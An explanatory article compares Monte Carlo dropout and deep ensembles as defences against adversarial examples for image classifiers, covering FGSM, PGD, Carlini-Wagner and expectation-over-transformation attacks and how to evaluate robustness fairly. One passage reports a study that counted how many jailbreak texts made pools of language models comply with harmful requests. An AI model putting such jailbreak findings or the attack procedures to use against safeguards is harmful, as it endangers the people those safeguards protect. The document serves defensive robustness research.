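# Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles as defences against adversarial examples

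## What are adversarial examples, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, and the change to its pixels can be too small for a person to see. A neural network that classified the original correctly then misclassifies the altered version, often with high confidence. One family of defences averages the outputs of several networks instead of using one, in the hope that a change that causes an error in one network will not cause errors in the rest.

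Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) creates several networks from one trained network by switching off a different random selection of its units on each run. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. A deep ensemble needs a training run for each network, while MC dropout needs only one, so a defender choosing between them wants to know how much more protection the extra training provides.

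### Attacks as optimisation

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and returns a probability for each class. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the correct label y gets a low probability. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to push the same number up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a constrained maximisation:

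maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. A norm measures the size of the change, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three in wide use. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. L2 is the Euclidean distance. L∞ is the biggest change to any one pixel, so an attacker with an L∞ budget may alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than ε. A robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. Mądry and colleagues used L∞ throughout their main experiments, but they allowed 0.3 on a scale from zero to one for MNIST (handwritten digits, nearly pure black and white) and only 8 brightness steps out of 255, about 0.03, for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

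Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain why such small budgets suffice. If n inputs have weights of average magnitude m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn. The L∞ size of the change is ε however many inputs there are, but its effect on the sum grows with n, and even a 28-by-28 digit image has 784 inputs. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be affected in the same way.

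That argument led them to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and FGSM changes every pixel by ε in that direction. This requires one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM raised the error rate of a maxout network, a strong design at the time, to 89.4%.

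Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The projection Π moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Attackers usually begin from a random point within the budget and may restart several times. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured, without proof, that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

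The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. It fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

The function f is zero or below exactly when the network outputs the class the attacker wants. In the version Carlini and Wagner chose, f compares the network's raw score for that class with the highest raw score among the others. The constant c balances the two terms, and a binary search finds a good value for it. When comparing variants, they ran 20 rounds of that search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, whereas FGSM takes a single step. The attack became known for breaking defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on every image. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open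 Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as a benchmark that needs more computation than FGSM and is generally stronger.

The Carlini-Wagner attack as described above is targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the model should predict. FGSM and PGD in the forms above are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches the goal, so it depends on whether the attack is targeted.

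### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. Carlini and Wagner call the assumption that an attacker has access to these both conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model can often train a substitute and attack that.

A transfer attack is computed on one model and used against another. It works because networks that learn the same task tend to learn similar functions. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep maxout network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This matters for ensembles because their members have all learned the same task.

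An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence it faces. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive, because an attacker who has every weight of a model can still run standard PGD against it and ignore the random masks or the detector that the defender has added. If the defender rejects inputs on which the model is uncertain, an adaptive attacker searches for a perturbation that changes the predicted label while keeping the measured uncertainty low. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) recount earlier attacks of this kind in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*.

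### Adversarial training

The most direct defence trains a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice, each training step attacks the current network and then updates its weights on the attacked inputs.

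Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on clean and FGSM-attacked digits, weighted equally, and its error on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets overfit to those examples and had no robustness against PGD. They generated their training examples with a seven-step PGD attack instead.

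Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Their CIFAR-10 network shows how much robust accuracy depends on the attack. With a budget of 8 out of 255, the network scored 56.1% against white-box FGSM, 45.8% against 20-step PGD, and 64.2% against seven-step PGD examples transferred from an independently trained copy. Robustness also lowered its accuracy on clean images, to 87.3% from the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. These figures are from 2017, and the differences between attacks are more useful than the scores themselves.

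Adversarial training works on a single network, so it is the baseline for any ensemble defence. A developer can also adversarially train each member of an ensemble, but results for such an ensemble are weak evidence about the effect of averaging alone.

### Dropout, in training and afterwards

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) switched off each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time they presented a training example, so that no unit could depend on particular others being present. Each random choice of units to switch off, called a mask, leaves a sub-network, which Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) call a "thinned" network in *Dropout*. A layer of N units has 2ᴺ possible masks, and all the resulting sub-networks share one set of weights.

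The standard procedure switches dropout off at test time. Hinton and colleagues kept every unit, halved the outgoing weights to compensate, and ran the input through once. They showed that, for a network with a single hidden layer of N units, this one pass is equivalent to the geometric mean of the predictions of all 2ᴺ sub-networks. A network trained with dropout is therefore ordinarily used as a single deterministic model, and an attacker can treat it as one.

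Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, kept dropout on at test time. Their procedure runs the input through the network T times, each time with a new random mask, and averages the T outputs. It doesn't change the trained network, so anyone can apply it to an existing model that was trained with dropout. Ledda and colleagues also describe a looser variant, dropout injection, which adds masks to a network after training. Hinton and colleagues had found that a single pass with dropout off performs very much like an average over many sub-networks, so on clean images the averaged label should rarely differ from the ordinary one. The extra passes mainly add information about how much the outputs vary.

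In Gal and Ghahramani's formulas, p is the probability of keeping a unit, whereas "dropout rate" normally means the probability of switching it off.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train M networks separately from different random starting weights and average their predicted probabilities. They recommend M = 5 as a default. Each network trains on the whole training set, in its own random order. In their experiments, the random starting weights and order were enough, and adding bagging made the results worse. Bagging is an older way to make ensemble members differ, which trains each one on a random resample of the data containing only about 63% of the distinct examples.

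The original deep ensemble recipe optionally includes FGSM adversarial training, with ε at 1% of the input range, to smooth the predictions. A reader should therefore check whether a deep ensemble's members had adversarial training before crediting the ensemble with resisting an attack.

### One formula for both

Write K for the number of members. Both methods then compute the same thing:

p̄(y | x) = (1/K) Σₖ p(y | x, θₖ)

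The two methods differ only in where the weights θₖ come from. For MC dropout, K is T, and θₖ is the single trained set of weights with the k-th random mask applied. For a deep ensemble, K is M, and θₖ is the set of weights from the k-th training run.

Deep ensembles and MC dropout both take K forward passes per input, but a deep ensemble stores K sets of weights and MC dropout stores only one. The ensemble's members are fixed, so it always gives the same output for a given input. MC dropout draws new masks on each query, so its output varies, and an attacker does better by averaging gradients over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

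Both averages can be interpreted as Bayesian. A Bayesian treats the weights as uncertain and averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, each counted in proportion to its probability given the training data. This average can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so researchers approximate it. Gal and Ghahramani derived MC dropout as such an approximation, with each mask acting as one random sample of the weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, but Ledda and colleagues treat both methods as approximations of the Bayesian average, and Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, groups them as ensemble-based approximations. The average is over plausible weights for a given input, and it doesn't bound the error an attacker can cause by choosing the worst input within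 a perturbation limit.

### Holding the label and raising an alarm

An ensemble can defend against adversarial examples in two ways, and success at one does not imply success at the other. First, it can predict the correct label because enough members resist the perturbation to keep the averaged prediction correct. Robust accuracy measures this. Second, when the predicted label is wrong, disagreement among the members can still show that the input is suspect, and the system can then reject it or pass it to a person. The detection rate and the rate of false alarms on clean inputs together measure this.

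The case for the alarm rests on a hypothesis that Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, set out. If adversarial images lie away from natural images, in regions where the training data hardly constrain the model, then different plausible weights should give different answers there. Smith and Gal compare several measures of uncertainty, of which these are the most relevant:

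- Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) log p̄(y), summed over the classes. It is high whenever the average is undecided, from whatever cause.
- Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the members taken singly, I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ). It is the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement.
- The variance of the outputs is the mean squared distance between each member's probability and the average, taken over members and classes.

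Suppose three ensemble members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct one of two classes. The average is 0.6, so the ensemble still predicts the correct label. With natural logarithms, the predictive entropy is 0.673, close to the two-class maximum of 0.693. The members' own entropies are 0.325, 0.500 and 0.325. Subtracting their mean, 0.384, from the predictive entropy gives a mutual information of 0.289. The members' probabilities differ from the average by 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5, and the mean square of these differences is 0.127. The table compares this case with two in which the members agree.

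| Members' probabilities for the correct class | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.289 | 0.127 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |

Predictive entropy cannot distinguish the first two rows. The second could be a non-adversarial but ambiguous image, such as a scrawled digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, and a detector based on predictive entropy would flag it. Mutual information and variance respond only to the first row. These two measures usually rise and fall together. Smith and Gal showed why: the variance is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. In the first row, that term is 0.253, while the exact mutual information is 0.289.

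The third row should worry a defender most, because all the members are confident in the same wrong label and measures of disagreement can't detect the error. Smith and Gal point out that ordinary attacks already push in this direction, because raising the probability of a wrong class lowers the predictive entropy, and mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. An attacker can also target the uncertainty estimate and leave the label unchanged. Ledda and colleagues distinguish an overconfidence attack, which lowers the measured uncertainty so that bad predictions look reliable, from an underconfidence attack, which raises it on every input until the operators stop trusting the system.

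## Why would several networks be harder to fool than one, and do dropout sub-networks differ enough?

To fool an averaged prediction, an attacker needs one perturbation that works against most of the networks at once. The fewer weaknesses the networks share, the harder this is than fooling a single network. Averaging five copies of the same network gives no protection, because the copies share every weakness.

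An attacker usually has to fool most of the members, but can sometimes succeed by making a minority extremely confident in the wrong class. This is possible because the ensemble averages probabilities instead of counting votes. Suppose there are two classes, and two of three members give the correct one a probability of 0.6 while the third gives it 0.01. The average is 0.40, so the ensemble is wrong even though two members are right.

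### Why separately trained networks fail together

Networks that learn the same task end up with similar functions, so a perturbation that fools one often fools another. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports how often this happens on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM perturbations computed on one network, with a budget of 15 brightness steps, fooled a network of a different design between 16.0% and 54.4% of the time, depending on the pair. The rate also depended on direction, as attacks from VGG-13 fooled ResNet-152 16.0% of the time, while attacks from ResNet-152 fooled VGG-13 43.3% of the time. A refined version of the same attack raised the range to between 34.4% and 84.6%.

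Those networks had different architectures. The members of a deep ensemble normally share an architecture and training data, so there is even less reason to expect them to have different weaknesses.

Attackers also use averaging. The attack in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) averages the raw scores of two networks, computes a perturbation against that average, and tries it on other networks. The paper's method had the highest success rate of the attacks compared in all six pairings, and it improved results even against adversarially trained targets. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that a weakness common to the attacked networks tends to exist in unseen networks too. Training more members separately doesn't remove such a weakness.

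*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared weakness across a pool of models. Its score is the smallest number of distinct perturbed inputs that together fool a chosen share of the pool, divided by the number of models. In a pool of 20, a score of 0.05 means one perturbed input is enough. Computing the exact minimum is intractable in general, so the paper estimates it with a greedy search that attacks all the models jointly, sets aside those it fools, and repeats the attack on the rest.

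Their MNIST experiment used three pools of 20 classifiers. In the least diverse pool, the networks differed only in their random starting weights, as in a deep ensemble but without separate data orders. The middle pool also varied the training regime, and the most diverse pool varied the architecture too. At an L∞ budget of 0.05, the most diverse pool scored substantially higher than the other two, and it kept its lead at larger budgets. It's hard to say how much diversity contributed, because some of the architectures in that pool may be harder to fool individually, and the score is set to 1 whenever no collection of perturbations reaches the chosen share.

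In a second experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 varied classifiers further on labels from a single teacher network. An attacker then needed fewer distinct attacks to defeat the pool, although the success rate against individual models barely changed. They found a similar pattern in language models. Before any shared fine-tuning, an attacker needed an average of 5.41 distinct attack texts to make all eight models in one pool comply with a harmful request. The average was 4.07 after fine-tuning on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and 3.82 after further fine-tuning on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate pool of ten small language models, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while the pool's score fell by 15.0%.

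None of these pools was an averaged ensemble, and none used dropout. Attacking an average is harder than attacking these pools, because several perturbations that each fool only a few members are of no use. The results still show that testing members one at a time can miss a weakness they all share.

### A linear illustration

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how strongly the benefit of using several networks depends on the weaknesses they share.

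Suppose an ensemble has M members, each of which computes a linear score sₖ(x) = wₖ · x + bₖ that is positive when the member is right. Suppose also that each gradient wₖ has length 1, all members have the same score m on the input, and every pair of gradients has the same cosine r, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. To fool one member, the attacker moves the input a distance m directly against that member's gradient.

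The averaged score is also m, but its gradient is the average of the wₖ, and that average is shorter than 1 because the members partly cancel. Squaring it gives M terms equal to 1 and M(M − 1) terms equal to r, all divided by M², so

‖w̄‖ = √((1 + (M − 1)r) / M)

The attacker now has to move the input a distance m/‖w̄‖. The table gives that distance as a multiple of the distance for a single member.

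| Cosine r between members' gradients | 5 members | 30 members | Limit as M grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 5.48 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 2.77 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Adding members gives almost no extra protection when the members are highly similar. At r = 0.9, going from five members to thirty raises the multiple only from 1.04 to 1.05, and two members at r = 0.8 do as well as an unlimited number at r = 0.9. This matters for MC dropout because its main attraction is that it can add members without more training. If dropout sub-networks have closely aligned gradients, thirty passes will give less protection than two networks whose gradients differ moderately.

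Averaging multiplies the members' existing robustness, which is very small in an ordinary network, so even perpendicular gradients have a limited effect. If a single network fails at a tenth of the attacker's budget, the average of five such networks with r = 0 fails at 22% of it.

These multiples apply to L2 budgets. For an L∞ budget, the averaged gradient's length is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so the multiples change, but the benefit still comes from members' gradients cancelling.

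### Where real networks depart from the illustration

Unlike a linear model's gradient, a neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so two networks can have perpendicular gradients at the original image and aligned ones a short distance away. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training ensembles whose members share fewer weaknesses, deals with this by adding a second quantity, smoothness. A model is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, measured in L2. A linear model has β = 0.

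The paper proves lower and upper bounds on the probability that an attack transfers between two models. The lower bound behaves roughly like C − k√(1 − S), where C and k are positive constants and S is the lowest cosine between the two models' loss gradients on any input. Similar gradients therefore guarantee some transfer. Attacks can still transfer between models with dissimilar gradients, because two decision boundaries can run arbitrarily close together while being perpendicular almost everywhere, like two interlocking zigzags. Low transfer is guaranteed only when the gradients are perpendicular and the models are also smooth.

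Measurements of real networks disagree on how informative the cosine is. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes it as an almost perfect predictor of transfer between different arrangements of one defence. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, the average cosine between the attacked networks and the unseen ones was only 0.024 for a standard attack, yet common weaknesses still tended to carry over. Even a cosine that small can be meaningful because images have so many dimensions. Two random directions in the space of a 224-by-224 colour image typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

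Low transfer of adversarial examples between members is not enough to make an ensemble robust either. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found this with two-member CIFAR-10 ensembles under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Transfer rates measure how often a perturbation computed on one member also fools the other, but an attacker with access to both can search for a perturbation that fools them together.

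The illustration also gives all members equal scores and gradients of equal length, which real members won't have. With more than two classes, different members may be closest to different wrong labels, which makes them harder to push in the same direction.

Developers can train ensemble members to have different weaknesses, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) and *DVERGE* (2020) do. In a three-member *DVERGE* ensemble, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another, far fewer than in the other ensembles tested. Members of an ordinary deep ensemble differ only because of their random starting weights and data order, and MC dropout sub-networks differ only in their masks.

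### How different are dropout sub-networks?

Dropout sub-networks are likely to be similar because they share units and weights. With a dropout rate of 0.1, each mask keeps about 90% of a layer's units, so two random masks have about 81% of the units in common, and the weights between those shared units are identical. At a rate of 0.5, the overlap drops to about 25%, but each sub-network is left with only about half of the layer's units.

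Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether this similarity extends to predictions. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some of the experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They sampled dropout sub-networks by applying dropout to one trained network many times, each time at a randomly chosen rate, and recording the predictions. They compared these samples with networks trained separately from different random starting weights, and with samples drawn around a single trained network in three other ways.

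Fort and colleagues measured diversity as the share of test images on which a sampled network and a reference network predict different labels, divided by the sampled network's error rate. They divided by the error rate because a worse network disagrees more often simply by making more mistakes. When they plotted this score against accuracy, independently trained networks had a better combination of the two than dropout samples or any of the other three sampling methods. The gap widened with harder datasets and stronger networks. In a two-dimensional projection of the smallest network's predictions, the dropout samples stayed close to the network they came from, and samples from different training runs did not overlap.

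They also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers, a kind of image not in their training data, and measured how much five samples from each method disagreed. Their measure equals the mutual information defined earlier, up to a constant factor. It was 0.384 for independently trained networks, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for samples taken around one network or along one training run. The methods closest to dropout are among those with the lower figures, but the published list has no figure for dropout itself.

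Fort and colleagues found that even separately trained networks disagreed less often than they would if their errors were independent, which fits the transfer results above. With independent errors, two ten-class networks that are each 90% accurate would disagree on about 19% of images.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who introduced deep ensembles, compared them with MC dropout using equal numbers of members, which is the fairest basis when each member requires one forward pass. On MNIST, they used a network with three hidden layers of 200 units and a dropout rate of 0.1, after finding that 0.5 did worse. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they used a larger convolutional network. On both datasets, deep ensembles beat MC dropout on accuracy and on two measures of the quality of the predicted probabilities.

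They then showed the MNIST models images of letters, for which no digit is correct. As they added members, the deep ensemble's predictive entropy rose much faster than MC dropout's, and MC dropout continued to label some letters as digits with high confidence. A defender who hopes to use uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs would want the ensemble's behaviour, though letters are not adversarial examples.

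Dropout did better on part of the paper's regression benchmark. On a protein dataset, for example, its root-mean-square error was 4.36, against 4.71 for a deep ensemble of five networks. The ensemble did better on negative log-likelihood, which takes the predicted uncertainty into account, with 2.83 against 2.89 (lower is better). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest that their ensembles had larger errors because they trained the members to optimise likelihood instead of squared error. They also took the dropout figures from earlier published work instead of rerunning the experiments.

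Adding more networks brought diminishing returns even when they were trained independently. On ImageNet, one network had a top-1 error of 22.2%, an average of five had 19.1%, and an average of ten had 18.7%.

Later papers mostly accept that deep ensembles outperform MC dropout. *Ex uno plures* (2021) assumes MC dropout is inferior and proposes non-overlapping sub-networks. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes dropout's poorer calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) largely to its sensitivity to the dropout rate. If so, tuning the rate could narrow the gap with ensembles.

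### Recent evidence on both sides

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether dropout's uncertainty grows where training data are missing. They generated noisy points from a known curve, left a gap in the middle of the input range, and fitted a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units. They compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, which model uncertainty directly. The uncertainty of both benchmarks grew inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, as it should. MC dropout's uncertainty stayed roughly constant everywhere, even where its predictions were far off. A two-dimensional version of the test gave the same result.

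When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random starts, the uncertainty did widen in the gap in the training data, because the networks disagreed most there. This agrees with Fort and colleagues' account, in which most of the useful disagreement comes from separate training. If adversarial images lie in regions with little training data, as uncertainty-based detection assumes, a dropout uncertainty estimate that stays flat in those regions would fail to flag them. However, the experiments used small regression problems and included neither a standard deep ensemble nor an adversarial attack.

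The contrary evidence comes from engineering. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained networks on 85 simulations to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms in a crash, then tested them on five others. One network learned its dropout rates during training and used 50 passes per prediction. The alternative was a deep ensemble of ten networks with the same architecture but no dropout. For each method, Chavare drew a band two standard deviations either side of the average prediction and counted how often it contained the simulated displacement of one point on the beam. A well-calibrated band would contain it about 95% of the time.

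| | MC dropout, 50 passes | Deep ensemble, 10 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time steps inside the band | 100% | 42.2% |
| Mean width of the band | 13.75 mm | 7.65 mm |
| Mean prediction error | 4.50% | 2.89% |

The ensemble was more accurate but far too confident. Nine of its ten networks had converged to nearly the same solution and shared the same bias. On one test run they agreed so closely that the true displacement fell inside their band at only 5% of time steps. The tenth network had trained badly, and its disagreement with the others widened the band on three of the five runs, so that the band contained the true displacement at about two-thirds of time steps there. Chavare concludes that disagreement between members can't reveal an error they all make.

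Dropout's 100% coverage is less impressive than it looks, because a wide enough band always contains the truth and the dropout band was almost twice as wide as the ensemble's. Its average width varied little between test runs, from 12.6 to 15.3 mm, and tracked the error only loosely. The run with the largest error had the widest band, but the narrowest band belonged to a run whose error was in the middle of the five. Chavare found that the band widened in the later stages of each crash, where models of this kind tend to drift, so it was not as flat as in the experiments of Djupskås and colleagues. The comparison covers only five test runs, one point on the beam and designs that varied in just two thicknesses. Chavare notes that more varied designs might make the ensemble's members differ more.

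These clean-data comparisons don't show which method is more robust, because none of them includes an attacker. They average over inputs that weren't chosen to cause errors, whereas an attacker searches for an input on which the members fail together. Disagreement over labels also tends to come from images that are already hard for the members to classify, while robust accuracy depends largely on images that every member classifies correctly before the attack. The closest evidence here is that dropout sub-networks make similar predictions, which makes it plausible that their gradients are similar too. But two functions can have nearly equal outputs and quite different slopes, so this finding doesn't provide a value of r for dropout sub-networks or for deep ensembles.

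## How can the two be attacked and scored fairly?

Running the same attack code against both methods can make MC dropout look more robust than it is. A deep ensemble's gradient at a given image is always the same, so PGD can follow it as it would for a single network. MC dropout's gradient changes with every new draw of masks, so a step that raises the loss under one set of masks may do little under the next.

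The result then depends on the settings of the attack code. Deep-learning libraries normally turn dropout off when a model is in evaluation mode. If the tester leaves it off, the attack runs against the ordinary deterministic network, and the perturbations fool the dropout model only if they transfer to it. If the tester turns it on, each step follows the gradient from the current random draw of dropped units. The attack library adversarial-attacks-pytorch uses one draw per step by default in its version of APGD, an automated form of PGD described below. One draw can be too few for a dropout model, though it is enough for a deep ensemble.

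### Expectation over transformation

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used it to attack classifiers that randomise their inputs or their units. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

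∇ₓ E[p(y | x, θ)] = E[∇ₓ p(y | x, θ)] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ p(y | x, θᵢ)

Here E is the average over all possible masks. The attacker estimates it from k random ones, and θᵢ stands for the weights under the i-th. Combined with PGD, the procedure is:

1. Start from a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. Draw k new masks and run the current input through the k sub-networks.
3. Average the k outputs, compute the loss of that average, and find its gradient with respect to the input. This takes one backward pass per mask.
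4. Take an ordinary PGD step with that gradient.
5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.
6. Test the finished perturbation on masks that the attack did not use.

Athalye and colleagues found that k = 10 gave useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that closely resembles dropout.

Forty PGD steps against a deep ensemble of five take 40 × 5 = 200 backward passes. The same 40 steps against MC dropout with 20 draws per step take 40 × 20 = 800. If a tester limits both attacks to 200 passes, the attack on dropout can use only five draws per step for 40 steps, or 20 draws per step for ten steps.

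Giving each attack the same amount of computation is therefore a poor standard of fairness. Athalye and colleagues argue that artificially restricting an attacker's computing power is not meaningful, and that a defence is no more robust just because it takes ten times as long to attack. It is fairer to run each attack until further steps, restarts or draws stop lowering the robust accuracy.

The linear illustration from the previous section shows roughly how many dropout masks an attacker needs to sample. If r is again the cosine between any two sub-networks' gradients, the average of k sampled gradients has a cosine of √(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)) with the average over all masks. In a linear model, a single L2 step along the sampled average achieves that same fraction of the best possible effect.

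| Cosine r between sub-networks' gradients | 1 draw | 5 draws | 20 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An attack that samples only one dropout mask loses the most strength when the sub-networks differ most, so it overstates robustness most for the most diverse dropout models. If dropout sub-networks are as similar as their predictions suggest, a few masks should be enough. PGD also samples new masks at each step, and in a linear model, 40 small steps with one mask each move the input in roughly the same direction as 40 masks used together.

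### How many draws do the attacker and defender need?

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, studied the case where an attacker computes a perturbation δ on one set of draws and the defender classifies the result with another. For a classifier with linear scores, they proved that the label stays correct exactly when, for every wrong class,

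margin / (‖g‖ · cos α) > ‖δ‖

The margin is the correct class's lead over the wrong class on the defender's draws, g is the gradient of the margin, and α is the angle between the perturbation and the direction in which the margin falls fastest. If α is 90 degrees or more, the perturbation cannot succeed, however large it is.

Extra draws by the attacker reduce the noise in δ, which makes the angle smaller and the attack stronger. Extra draws by the defender also make the angle smaller, but they shorten g, because noise lengthens a gradient estimated from few samples. Däubener and Fischer showed that the effects of the smaller angle and the shorter g cancel on average, so the number of passes the defender averages shouldn't change robustness.

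The test used CIFAR-10 and two wide residual networks, with dropout rates of 0.3 and 0.6. The attack took a single gradient step with an L2 budget of 0.3, using 100 draws. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| Defender's passes | Clean accuracy, rate 0.3 | Robust accuracy, rate 0.3 | Clean accuracy, rate 0.6 | Robust accuracy, rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.08% | 42.64% | 92.68% | 47.18% |
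| 5 | 92.57% | 42.73% | 93.51% | 47.00% |
| 10 | 92.66% | 42.69% | 93.60% | 47.01% |
| 100 | 92.74% | 42.82% | 93.69% | 47.02% |

A hundred MC dropout passes gave slightly better clean accuracy than one, and practically the same robust accuracy. A defender therefore can't count on extra passes to improve robustness. The test used a one-step attack, though, so both robust accuracies are probably too high.

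Using more draws did help the attacker, though for the network with a dropout rate of 0.3, most of the gain came with the first five. The size of the effect is clearer in another experiment, where Däubener and Fischer tested a different kind of random network that they built from an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model. Its robust accuracy was 48.0% when the attacker used one draw, 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten. A test with one draw would therefore have overstated its robustness by at least four percentage points.

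They also ran PGD for 100 steps, drawing new dropout masks at every step, so the attack used 100 sub-networks with one draw per step and 500 with five. Robust accuracy was lower than under the one-step attack, and more draws lowered it further. The network with the higher dropout rate was still the more robust of the two. Randomness may not be the only reason, because that network's average gradient was also shorter (0.060 against 0.071), and a shorter gradient protects a deterministic network too.

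Däubener and Fischer argue that the attacker cannot completely cancel the randomness with any number of draws, because the defender's draws will always be different. But their algebra implies that, in the linear case, this remaining randomness gives no protection on average. With unlimited draws, the attacker reduces the margin by the same expected amount as if the classifier were fixed and fully averaged, and the defender's randomness only makes individual results vary around that amount.

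### Choices that change the measured robustness

Computing a perturbation on one member of a deep ensemble and testing it on the average is a transfer attack, and usually a weak one, because the other members' gradients point in different directions. The equivalent for MC dropout is to attack the network with dropout turned off. This may be much stronger, because a single pass closely approximates the average over masks and its gradient has no noise. A 40-step attack of this kind needs only 40 backward passes, so a tester has no reason to leave it out.

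When attacking the average, the order of operations matters. Many implementations compute a loss for each member and average the losses, but the model's prediction comes from averaged probabilities. For the cross-entropy loss −log p, the correct gradient is

∇ₓ(−log p̄) = Σₖ wₖ ∇ₓ(−log pₖ), with wₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

Suppose three members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct label. The attack should weight their losses by 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06, so that it concentrates on the two members that are still right. Averaging the three losses puts a third of the weight on a member the attack has already fooled.

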